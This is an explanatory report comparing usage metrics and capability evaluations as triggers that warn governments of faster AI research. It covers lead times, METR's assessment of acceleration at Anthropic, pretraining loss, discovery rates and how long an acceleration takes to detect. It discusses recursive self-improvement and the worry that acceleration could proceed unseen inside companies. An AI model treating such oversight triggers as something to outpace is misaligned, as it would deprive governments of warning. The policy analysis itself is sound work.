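# Usage Triggers and Capability Tests as Early Warning of Faster AI Research

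## What the two kinds of trigger measure

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of the work of developing AI systems. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the companies that build the most advanced models, staff use the companies' own models to write code that goes into the next models. In the 1960s, the mathematician Irving John Good described an extreme version, a machine able to design better machines, and predicted that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Writers on AI now call the fully automated loop recursive self-improvement, and no company has reached it. A partly automated loop could still shorten the time between generations of models, so a government that needs time to prepare for the next generation has reason to want a warning.

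A warning of faster AI research could draw on records of how much AI the companies use in their own research, or on tests of what their models can do. Which of these gives earlier notice depends on what the government wants notice of, though people commonly expect tests to give early notice and usage records to give late notice.

### The work, and AI's place in it

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) splits AI research and development (R&D) into four activities: coming up with ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments (mostly writing and debugging code and collecting data), running the experiments, and analysing the results.

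AI has progressed further in some of these activities than in others. In an early trial of idea selection, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and in some cases they beat human experts. AI is much further along in coding. Running a small experiment may only require starting a program, but a large training run uses many machines, and engineers have to watch for signs of failure and improvise repairs. Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI helps with this work. In analysis, models draw charts and look for patterns across runs.

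The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), places most of AI's value in engineering, especially coding. One participant, an employee of a leading company, had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built by himself. By November 2026, AI's role had widened. The *Technical primer* published that month by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that agents (models that act on their own over many steps) write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects propose and test their own ideas. It adds that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to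 pursue.

### Usage metrics, capability evaluations and triggers

A usage metric measures AI use in real research work. A familiar example is the AI-written share of merged code, which is code a company has accepted into its shared codebase. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic put that share at 80% in May 2026.

Whether a usage trigger fires depends on which kind of usage it counts. *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) reports two further figures that Anthropic published in September 2026: AI led about 26% of the company's R&D work and collaborated on 90% of it. The 26% figure is more informative because it covers work that AI completed with only high-level supervision. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 policy paper from GovAI, puts that figure at 1% five months earlier. AI's share at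 Anthropic, measured within about half a year, was therefore 80% by merged code, 90% by collaboration and 26% by AI-led work. A trigger set at 50% would have fired on the first two measures but not the third.

Uplift and acceleration describe speed, which no usage metric measures. Uplift is how much faster or more productive researchers are with AI than without it. Acceleration is a rise in the rate of AI progress compared with a stated earlier period. In a twofold acceleration, two years of progress at the earlier rate happen in one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated a roughly twofold acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores over the past year. Uplift need not equal acceleration, because an engineer who writes code three times as fast may still wait just as long for a free computer to run it on.

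A capability evaluation, or test for short, measures what a model can do under controlled conditions. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of seven research-engineering tasks. Other tests measure a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

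Capability tests also have weaknesses, including the elicitation gap and saturation. The elicitation gap is the difference between the best a model can do and what it does on a test. Poor tools or instructions widen this gap. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Chan and colleagues noted that Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in early 2026, had already saturated all of the company's cybersecurity tests.

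A trigger is a stated value of an indicator at which a stated action must follow. A hypothetical trigger would require a company to notify the government within a week once AI leads half of the company's research work. The required action distinguishes a trigger from a statistic. Without a stated value, the company could argue indefinitely about whether it had to act yet. Several companies already have such triggers in their safety frameworks, the documents in which they commit to precautions. Toner and colleagues describe frameworks that require stronger safety and security measures when a model can automate AI research. Outside the companies, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan, Cundy and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop where 20 experts generally agreed on two thresholds for autonomous AI research and four accompanying policy recommendations.

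### Before or after what?

The words "leading" and "lagging" come from the study of business cycles. In late summer 1937, as the American economy slid into a steep recession, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the National Bureau of Economic Research for a list of statistics that would best show when the recession was about to end. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns delivered one in six weeks (Moore 1983, *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators*). Their bulletin, later reprinted as *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals* (1961), drew on the timing of 487 statistical series and was published in May 1938, a month before the recovery began.

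Economists have since sorted such series into three groups. A leading indicator moves before a named event, a coincident indicator moves with it, and a lagging indicator moves after it. Building permits are a leading indicator of spending on housing construction because a builder takes out a permit before starting the house, then spends money on it for months. Many leading series record a decision or a commitment, as Moore (1983) argued in *Why the Leading Indicators Really Do Lead*, and decisions take time to have an effect.

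AI research automation has a comparable sequence.

1. A company trains a model that can do some piece of research work.
2. The company's staff adopt the model for that work.
3. Research speeds up.
4. Better models arrive sooner than they otherwise would have.
5. People outside the company notice.

The fourth step feeds the first, which is why people worry about the loop. The fifth can come very late. Companies often use new models in-house before releasing them, and Toner and colleagues thought an enormous acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the company.

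Capability evaluations measure the first step and usage metrics measure the second, so evaluations are commonly expected to give earlier warning. Toner and colleagues wrote that benchmarks can lead "because capabilities precede adoption", and they classed information about use inside companies as a "trailing" indicator. Chan and colleagues likewise call capability evaluations leading indicators of whether AI could automate AI research.

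Whether a usage metric is a leading, coincident or lagging indicator depends on the event it is compared with. Usage lags the arrival of a capable model. It coincides with automation almost by definition, because automation is the use of AI in research. It may well lead acceleration, the third step, since researchers have to adopt a tool before it can speed them up. A government that mainly fears acceleration should therefore not dismiss usage figures merely because they trail capability.

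Economists met the same difficulty early. Zarnowitz (1992), in *Cyclical Indicators*, observed that there are potentially as many sets of indicators as there are targets. Unemployment, for example, tends to turn before the economy at the peak of a boom but after it at the bottom of a slump. Mitchell and Burns put several bond yield series at both the top and the bottom of their list of indicators, a puzzle that Moore (1983) took up in *When Lagging Indicators Lead*. Yields fall before a recovery, and the cheaper credit helps to bring it about. Once business has revived, demand for loans pushes yields up again. Whether an indicator leads or lags therefore depends on which of its movements is meant, as well as on the event. For a usage metric, the movement is set by the value at which the trigger fires, since a rise from 1% to 10% may come before an acceleration and a rise from 80% to 90% after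 it.

The analogy with business cycles is limited because an acceleration of AI research driven by AI may happen only once. Moore wanted both an explanation and a record before he would trust an indicator, and he could check the order of events against about twenty peaks and as many troughs between 1885 and 1975. No comparable record exists for checking the timing of indicators of faster AI research. Calling a capability test "leading" is therefore based mostly on an argument about the order of steps in the chain, with little support from experience.

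### Lead time

Lead time is the time from the firing of a trigger to the event it warns of:

lead time = date of the event − date of firing

A positive lead time is advance notice. A negative one means that the trigger fired late.

A hypothetical company in 2030 has two triggers. The test trigger fires when evaluators report a model with a time horizon of one working week. The usage trigger fires when the company reports that AI leads half of its research work. The company finishes a model with the required time horizon on 1 February, and the test trigger fires on 1 March, when the evaluators report their result. By 1 June the staff have handed half of the research work to the model, and the usage trigger fires on 1 July, when the company reports this. Research reaches twice its former speed on 1 October. The company finishes its next model early, on 1 January 2031, and outsiders learn what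 has happened when the company releases that model on 1 April.

| Event | Date | Lead time, test trigger (fires 1 March 2030) | Lead time, usage trigger (fires 1 July 2030) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model becomes capable | 1 February 2030 | −1 month | −5 months |
| AI leads half of research work | 1 June 2030 | +3 months | −1 month |
| Research reaches twofold acceleration | 1 October 2030 | +7 months | +3 months |
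| Better model arrives early | 1 January 2031 | +10 months | +6 months |
| Outsiders notice | 1 April 2031 | +13 months | +9 months |

The test trigger fires four months before the usage trigger, so its lead time is four months longer in every row. The claim that tests give earlier notice than usage can therefore hold for any event. Whether usage gives notice too late depends on the event, because the usage trigger's lead time changes sign between the second row and the third.

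Even the four-month gap depends on the thresholds chosen, not on any inherent difference between tests and usage. If the company had set its usage trigger at a tenth of research work, the trigger might have fired in April. If it had required a time horizon of three months, the test trigger might not have fired until the next model in 2031, after the acceleration had begun. Reporting also delays both triggers in the example by a month. Real companies take time to report too. Anthropic's figure for August 2026, for example, reached the public in mid-September.

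The lead time needed depends on how long the response takes. In Moore's illustration, city managers who hear that a snowstorm is coming can send out the ploughs before traffic jams form. If the invented government needs six months to put a safeguard in place and starts when a trigger fires, it finishes a month before the twofold acceleration with the test trigger and three months after it with the usage trigger. It would probably need longer than six months. Chan and colleagues point out that understanding a new technology and working out a response already takes years, and that institutions may not speed up when AI progress does.

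A false alarm does a different kind of harm. Suppose the test trigger fires, but the staff find the model too unreliable to adopt, or they adopt it and research goes no faster. Either way, the government has imposed its safeguards for nothing. It may also have lost credibility, because companies and legislators who have seen one false alarm have less reason to act on the next. The test trigger's early position in the chain is a disadvantage here, because more steps lie between the test and the acceleration, and any of them can fail.

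Business-cycle statistics show the same trade-off between false alarms and missed events. Moore combined the indicators he had selected in 1950 into a leading and a lagging index. The United States had six recessions between 1948 and 1975, and the leading index fell before or during all of them. It also fell in 1951–52, 1962–63 and 1966–67, when growth slowed but no recession came. The lagging index fell in only one of those three periods. But the individual lagging series missed 27% of the economy's turning points over the same years, compared with 6% for the leading series.

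## How to tell when AI research has sped up

Calculating a trigger's lead time requires a date for the event it warns of. Unlike a model's release, an acceleration has no obvious date. Analysts infer one from a bend in some curve of AI progress, and different curves bend at different times or not at all.

Defining an acceleration in AI research includes choosing which curve to measure. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, asked forecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was before 2029, defined by growth in "effective compute" over a two-year period. Even so, some forecasters' written reasons suggested that they had a different definition in mind.

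Effective compute is a product:

effective compute = training compute × compute efficiency

Compute efficiency is how much model performance a developer gets from each unit of training compute, the calculation used to train a model. A method that trains an equally good model with half the compute doubles efficiency. This is probably the measure closest to what AI researchers produce, because better algorithms come from research, while more chips mostly come from spending. However, efficiency figures are trade secrets. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress in the autumn of 2026, but Anthropic did not let it publish them. Outsiders have to rely on benchmark scores, prediction errors and public discoveries instead.

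### Benchmark indices

A single benchmark is a poor measure of speed, because scores creep along near zero, shoot up and then flatten as the test saturates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The statistical model behind it gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. It then picks the values that bring

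expected score = S(a × (C − D))

as close as possible to the recorded scores. S is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get about half marks. Many models have taken several benchmarks, which lets the index place a model that took only new, hard tests on the same scale as one that took only old ones.

On this scale, the best score rose 14 points in a little over eleven months, from 144.6 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 158.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. Individual scores are not precise to a tenth of a point. For example, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156.2, with an interval from 153.7 to 159.7.

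The points are units of the fitted model, so a step from 130 to 140 may not be as large in practice as a step from 150 to 160. "Twice the slope" means only twice as many points per year, and a different assumption about how difficult the tasks are can change that ratio.

Progress on a capability index can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability for an earlier acceleration and found that three had sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. These models are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. In those months, companies were also letting models compute for longer on each question and using more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers during training. The fourth measure came from a coding test called WeirdML V2, and a single straight line fitted it best. That test allows five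 attempts and no outside tools, and companies had not been training their models for those conditions. The acceleration in the other three measures may partly reflect what companies were training their models to do.

Time horizons also appear to be growing faster. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about seven months for the older trend and about three and a half months for models released in 2025, raising growth from 3.3-fold to tenfold a year. But the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set. Without harder tasks, METR could not tell how much better the model was, so the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact.

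Combining several companies' figures can also bend a trend upward. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total grew faster, which can happen even if neither company speeds up. A curve of the best model from any developer can bend in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

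### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on work at the company from 12 August to 29 October by a team equal to about two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed employee surveys, data on training compute, headcount and AI use, and benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models. They did not try those models themselves, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

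The part of the evidence that METR could publish is based on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

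Doubts about the index predate the assessment. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the trend in spring 2026, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered two ordinary explanations. Anthropic might have trained an unusually large model, in which case later models would return to a slower pace of improvement. Or it might have tuned its models to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its version of the index relative to Epoch's.

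With public models alone, a critic could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, as Mowshowitz (2026) conceded in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Scores for newer, unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible, because they kept rising at the faster pace. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published earlier, to about 1.9. METR dated each unreleased model by the day it became available to most employees, so its curve shows progress earlier than any curve outsiders could draw from launch dates.

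A measured speedup depends as much on the earlier rate of progress as on the recent one. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterward look like an acceleration. The tests are also increasingly saturated, and they consist of well-specified tasks whose answers a program or an expert can grade. METR was uncertain how far the gains extend to more open-ended work.

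Taking all its evidence together, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. Some close observers had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

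Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions existed and mattered, and it acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

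The published figures support a speedup at Anthropic of anywhere from slight to threefold. The narrower claim of "about two" depends partly on trusting METR. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety threshold also involves a doubling, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had crossed that threshold by July.

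### How much of the acceleration AI caused

A faster pace counts as the event governments worry about only if AI is driving it. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration in October 2026, perhaps about 80%. At 80%, if the causes simply add together, a company working at twice its old pace would have worked at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but it was less sure about everything else. Factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now tried far more ideas. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how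 much of the speed-up was due to AI, and some of what persuaded METR is redacted.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Suppose that in a normal year more compute and better efficiency each add one unit to the logarithm of effective compute. Doubling the pace means adding four units a year instead of two. Compute still adds only one, so efficiency has to add three, which means improving three times as fast as before. If efficiency normally supplied two thirds of the growth, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's part in it.

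Researchers also need computers for their experiments, and AI does not directly provide more of those. Cotra assumed that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

research output ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If labour and experiment compute are weighted equally and compute stays the same, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She then raised her estimate to about ten, reasoning that easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. The figure is close to what Anthropic's staff said about themselves in informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. The agreement adds little support, because the equal weighting is a convenient assumption and a different weighting would give a different multiple.

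METR's account leaves two possible dates for the speed-up. Anthropic's index turned upwards around October 2025. AI became the main cause of the faster pace some time between then and October 2026, but METR did not publish a month. A usage trigger that fired in January 2026 would have been three months late by the first date and could have been months early by the second. The second date is the relevant one for a warning about AI research automation, but it can't be determined from the index.

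### Pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, reports how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict text they have not seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use this measure as a basis for shared safety standards.

The measure applies to a base model, which has been through pretraining, the long first stage of learning to predict text, but not through reinforcement learning. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. At each point in a text, one looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. Then

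log-perplexity = −(average of ln p)

On test text from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76, where lower scores are better. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as compute grows, would have suggested a slowdown.

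A sevenfold change in loss does not mean a sevenfold acceleration of AI progress, because there is no agreed conversion from loss to capability, and reinforcement learning can raise capability without changing the loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining loss. Their index scores were 127 and 149, and at 14 points a year, that gap is more than a year and a half of progress that the loss curve doesn't show. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss also barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, while later stages of training greatly improved the models.

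There is also an ordinary explanation for the break. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company then fixed the problem and released a model in about March 2026 that its president, Greg Brockman, had described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A company in that position would have had unused computing capacity and could have trained several larger models in quick succession, so its models' loss would drop steeply without any help from AI. The commenter offered this as the default explanation and did not claim to have proved it.

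OpenAI's chart cannot settle the matter because, as Raschka also noted, it does not show how much compute each model used. If the newer models used far more compute, the slope will flatten once spare capacity runs out. If better methods caused the drop, AI may have helped find them. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could make the figures hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted it, though OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text.

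Anthropic replied on 4 December with a loss curve of its own. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but stressed that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the last three points on the curve are unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model improved markedly on both loss and Anthropic's capability score. The article also quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train, which is less than many people had assumed. This fits METR's view that compute did not drive Anthropic's acceleration, although a ceiling on compute is weak evidence about how fast compute grew.

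### Rates of discovery

Benchmarks and loss both measure models. If AI is speeding up research in general, there should also be more discoveries. For *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR collected every public data series it could find and looked for changes in slope around January 2026.

| Series | Earlier pace | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
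| Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| Vulnerabilities in Microsoft products | 1,243 in 2025 | 1,927 by 11 August |
| New papers in combinatorics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Strength of Stockfish, a chess program | about 50 rating points a year since 2013 | no sign of acceleration |

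The clearest change is in the number of software vulnerabilities found, but part of it may come from people spending more on the search. Many of the additional vulnerabilities found in cURL were minor, and the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit has grown much more slowly. Mathematics is harder to judge because a paper doesn't necessarily contain a discovery. METR found three problems from well-known lists that AI had helped solve in 2026, and called this weak evidence of acceleration. Its counts stop in early August, before that autumn's series of AI-written proofs.

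METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, the field most like AI research. It followed seven problems, including a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible. Contestants and their predecessors have cut the training time about 700-fold since 2019, but AI had contributed only five of the improvements and a fairly small share of the progress. In a similar contest for an image classifier, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which was not unusually large compared with earlier improvements in that contest. METR found the lack of clear acceleration puzzling because earlier work had reported easy gains from AI on every optimisation problem tested.

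Secrecy may explain part of the puzzle. A company that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason to keep it secret, whereas people who find a security flaw usually report it so someone can fix it. AI companies have announced a few internal gains. Google DeepMind said that its AlphaEvolve system had cut the training time of a Gemini model by 1%, and OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with work that made generating text more than 15% more efficient. Research inside the companies could therefore be accelerating even though the public curves are flat. The flat curves are still evidence against the idea that current models speed up progress on any problem with a clear score. Public curves would also be a bad place to look for the first sign of faster AI research.

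### How long a change takes to show

Even a perfect index would confirm an acceleration late, because several models have to appear before a new slope stands out from the noise. For example, an index has been rising by 14 points a year when its pace doubles to 28. A new model appears on the day of the change and another every two months after that. Scores scatter around the true trend with an assumed standard deviation of 3 points. The analyst already knows the old slope exactly and fits a straight line to the new models alone.

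The uncertainty of the fitted slope is

standard error = 3 / √(sum of squared distances of the models' dates from their average date)

with dates in years. For five models the distances are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 months. Their squares add up to 40 square months, or 0.278 square years, and the standard error is 3 / √0.278, about 5.7 points a year. The new slope exceeds the old one by 14 points a year, which is about 2.5 standard errors. A common rule asks for two.

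| Models since the change | Months since the change | Standard error (points a year) | Expected difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 12.7 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 6 | 8.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 8 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

It takes at least five models, spanning eight months, for the expected difference in pace to reach two standard errors. Even then, chance would keep the measured difference below that threshold about one time in three. A smaller acceleration, to one and a half times the old pace, would take seven models and a full year to detect.

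The analyst could save two months and need only four models by assuming that the new line starts where the old one ended. But that assumption rules out a one-off jump followed by the old pace, which is the alternative critics raised about Mythos. In practice, analysts also have to estimate the old slope and search for the date of the break, which makes them more likely to find a bend by chance.

Publication adds further delay. METR's assessment came out thirteen months after the turn in Anthropic's index, and OpenAI released its loss record nine months after the break that METR found in it. In the example of the invented company, research reached twice its former speed on 1 October 2030. If the index's pace had doubled on the same day, analysts could not have confirmed it until about June 2031, eleven months after the usage trigger fired. A government that waited for proof of an acceleration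 from the index would act later than one that relied on either trigger.

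## Why usage figures trail capability

Staff at the invented company in the example took four months to hand half of the research work to a model that could already do it. Outsiders cannot measure that delay directly at a real company. But Anthropic has published several figures on how its staff use its model, Claude, which give some idea of how much of the delay comes from slow adoption and how much from slow reporting.

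### What Anthropic's figures count

The 80% figure for merged code comes from Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* and is the share of lines merged into production that the company can attribute to Claude. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its attribution system has gaps and because other programs generated some of the remaining lines.

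A line count gives a line in a routine settings file the same weight as a line in a new training method. It also doesn't measure who decided what to write. An engineer who plans a change in detail and has Claude type it adds as much to the figure as one who gives Claude a vague goal and lets it work out the details.

The September figures take account of that difference. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model graded the results on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI does most of a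 task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August and did none of it entirely alone. The 90% figure includes that 26% because it covers all work in which AI at least collaborates, so AI collaborated without leading on roughly 64%. Because Claude does the grading, a new version of the grader could change the figures even if nobody at Anthropic changed how they worked. Scribner also reports that critics attribute the milestone mainly to automated coding.

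The usage metrics rose at very different times. In January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code. In February, according to IT之家, AI still led less than 1% of the R&D work.

### The argument that use comes later

The case for treating usage as a late signal has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Staff can hand work to a model only if the model is able to do it.
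2. They also need tools that connect the model to the work, trust in its results, permission to let it act, and new habits.
3. Tools, trust, permission and habits take time to develop.
4. Usage therefore rises later than capability.

The first premise holds for work that a model completes successfully, but not for every kind of use. Staff can try a model on work it does badly, and managers can tell them to, so a metric that counts hours spent with AI could rise before the model is much help. The share of work that AI leads is less likely to rise early, provided that the grader checks whether the work succeeded.

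There is good evidence for the second premise. The number of lines each Anthropic engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself and engineers no longer had to copy its suggestions by hand. Models also improved that year, so better tools explain only part of the rise. Trust matters too. In interviews with Anthropic, many employees described starting with simple tasks and gradually delegating more complex ones. They preferred to delegate work that was easy to check, boring, or unlikely to do much harm if it went wrong. Permission can depend on a software setting, since Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default.

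How long usage takes to catch up with capability is less clear. In an August 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, respondents used Claude in about 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, according to *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025). This increase could reflect gradual adoption of abilities Claude already had. Claude also improved during that year, though, so staff may have taken up each new ability as soon as it arrived. The survey cannot separate the two explanations.

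Even if all three premises hold, they imply only that a particular use of AI comes after the ability it requires. The use may still come before a test detects that ability, because researchers who work with a model all day may find a use that no evaluator thought to test.

### Three delays before a government sees the figure

A usage figure reaches a government after three delays. The adoption delay is the time between a model becoming able to do some work and staff relying on it for that work. The measurement delay is the time the company then takes to produce a figure. The publication delay is the time between the company producing the figure and anyone outside seeing it.

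Merged code is quick to measure because software records every merge. However, code enters the count only after review, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, so Claude's work can wait in a queue before it is counted. The AI-led share takes more effort to measure because someone has to collect and grade thousands of tasks.

Surveys are easier to run but less reliable. METR (2026) criticised a survey of model use that Anthropic had cited in its February 2026 report on the risks its models pose, objecting to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed the survey. It added that earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. A company that wants a quick usage trigger would do better to rely on logs than on employees' estimates.

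The publication delay has varied from days to months. Anthropic surveyed its staff in August 2025, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, and published the results in December. The 80% figure for May 2026 appeared within days of the month's end, in an essay that Nolan (2026), a journalist at Fortune, dates to Thursday, 4 June. The August figures for AI-led and collaborative work were published on 17 September, two and a half to seven weeks after the work they describe.

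Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Anthropic will publish these measures regularly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the company plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations work inside it and monitor the metrics. Both plans are voluntary, and a company can stop publishing when the figures become awkward. Toner and colleagues said public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

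Capability results can be published just as late. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report is dated 8 May 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* limits its conclusions to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so they do not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released a month earlier. The METR review that followed in November covered models from 15 July, almost four months earlier. Kaplan remarked that companies rarely share pretraining loss.

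A fair comparison of the two kinds of trigger should therefore assume the same reporting rules for both. If the law required companies to report test results within a week and usage figures once a year, tests would seem to give much earlier warning, but most of the difference would come from the law. Only the adoption delay comes from usage itself, since better logs and a reporting deadline could reduce the measurement and publication delays to days.

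### Ability and use in Claude Code

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) compares what Anthropic's models can do with what people let them do. It measures the length of turns in Claude Code, where a turn runs from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. By contrast, METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours.

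METR's five-hour figure is the time a person would need for the task, while the 42-minute turn length is the time Claude runs. The roughly sevenfold difference therefore doesn't mean that people were using a seventh of the model's ability. If Claude works seven times as fast as a person, it finishes a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, and a user who gives it that task is already using all of the ability METR measured. A faster model would make the turn shorter still, so turn length can fall while both ability and use are rising.

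Test conditions also differ from ordinary use. METR's tests involve no human interaction, and mistakes have no real consequences. In ordinary use, Claude stops to ask for missing information and users interrupt to correct it. Someone with a deadline may reasonably avoid giving a model tasks it fails half the time.

Anthropic acknowledged that the numbers are not directly comparable but still concluded that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. The change in the longest turns over time is better evidence for this. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose smoothly from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. If ability alone determined turn length, the figure should have jumped with each new model release. The smooth rise suggests that people were gradually learning to trust models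 they already had, though Anthropic was also improving the product daily and users may have been attempting harder tasks.

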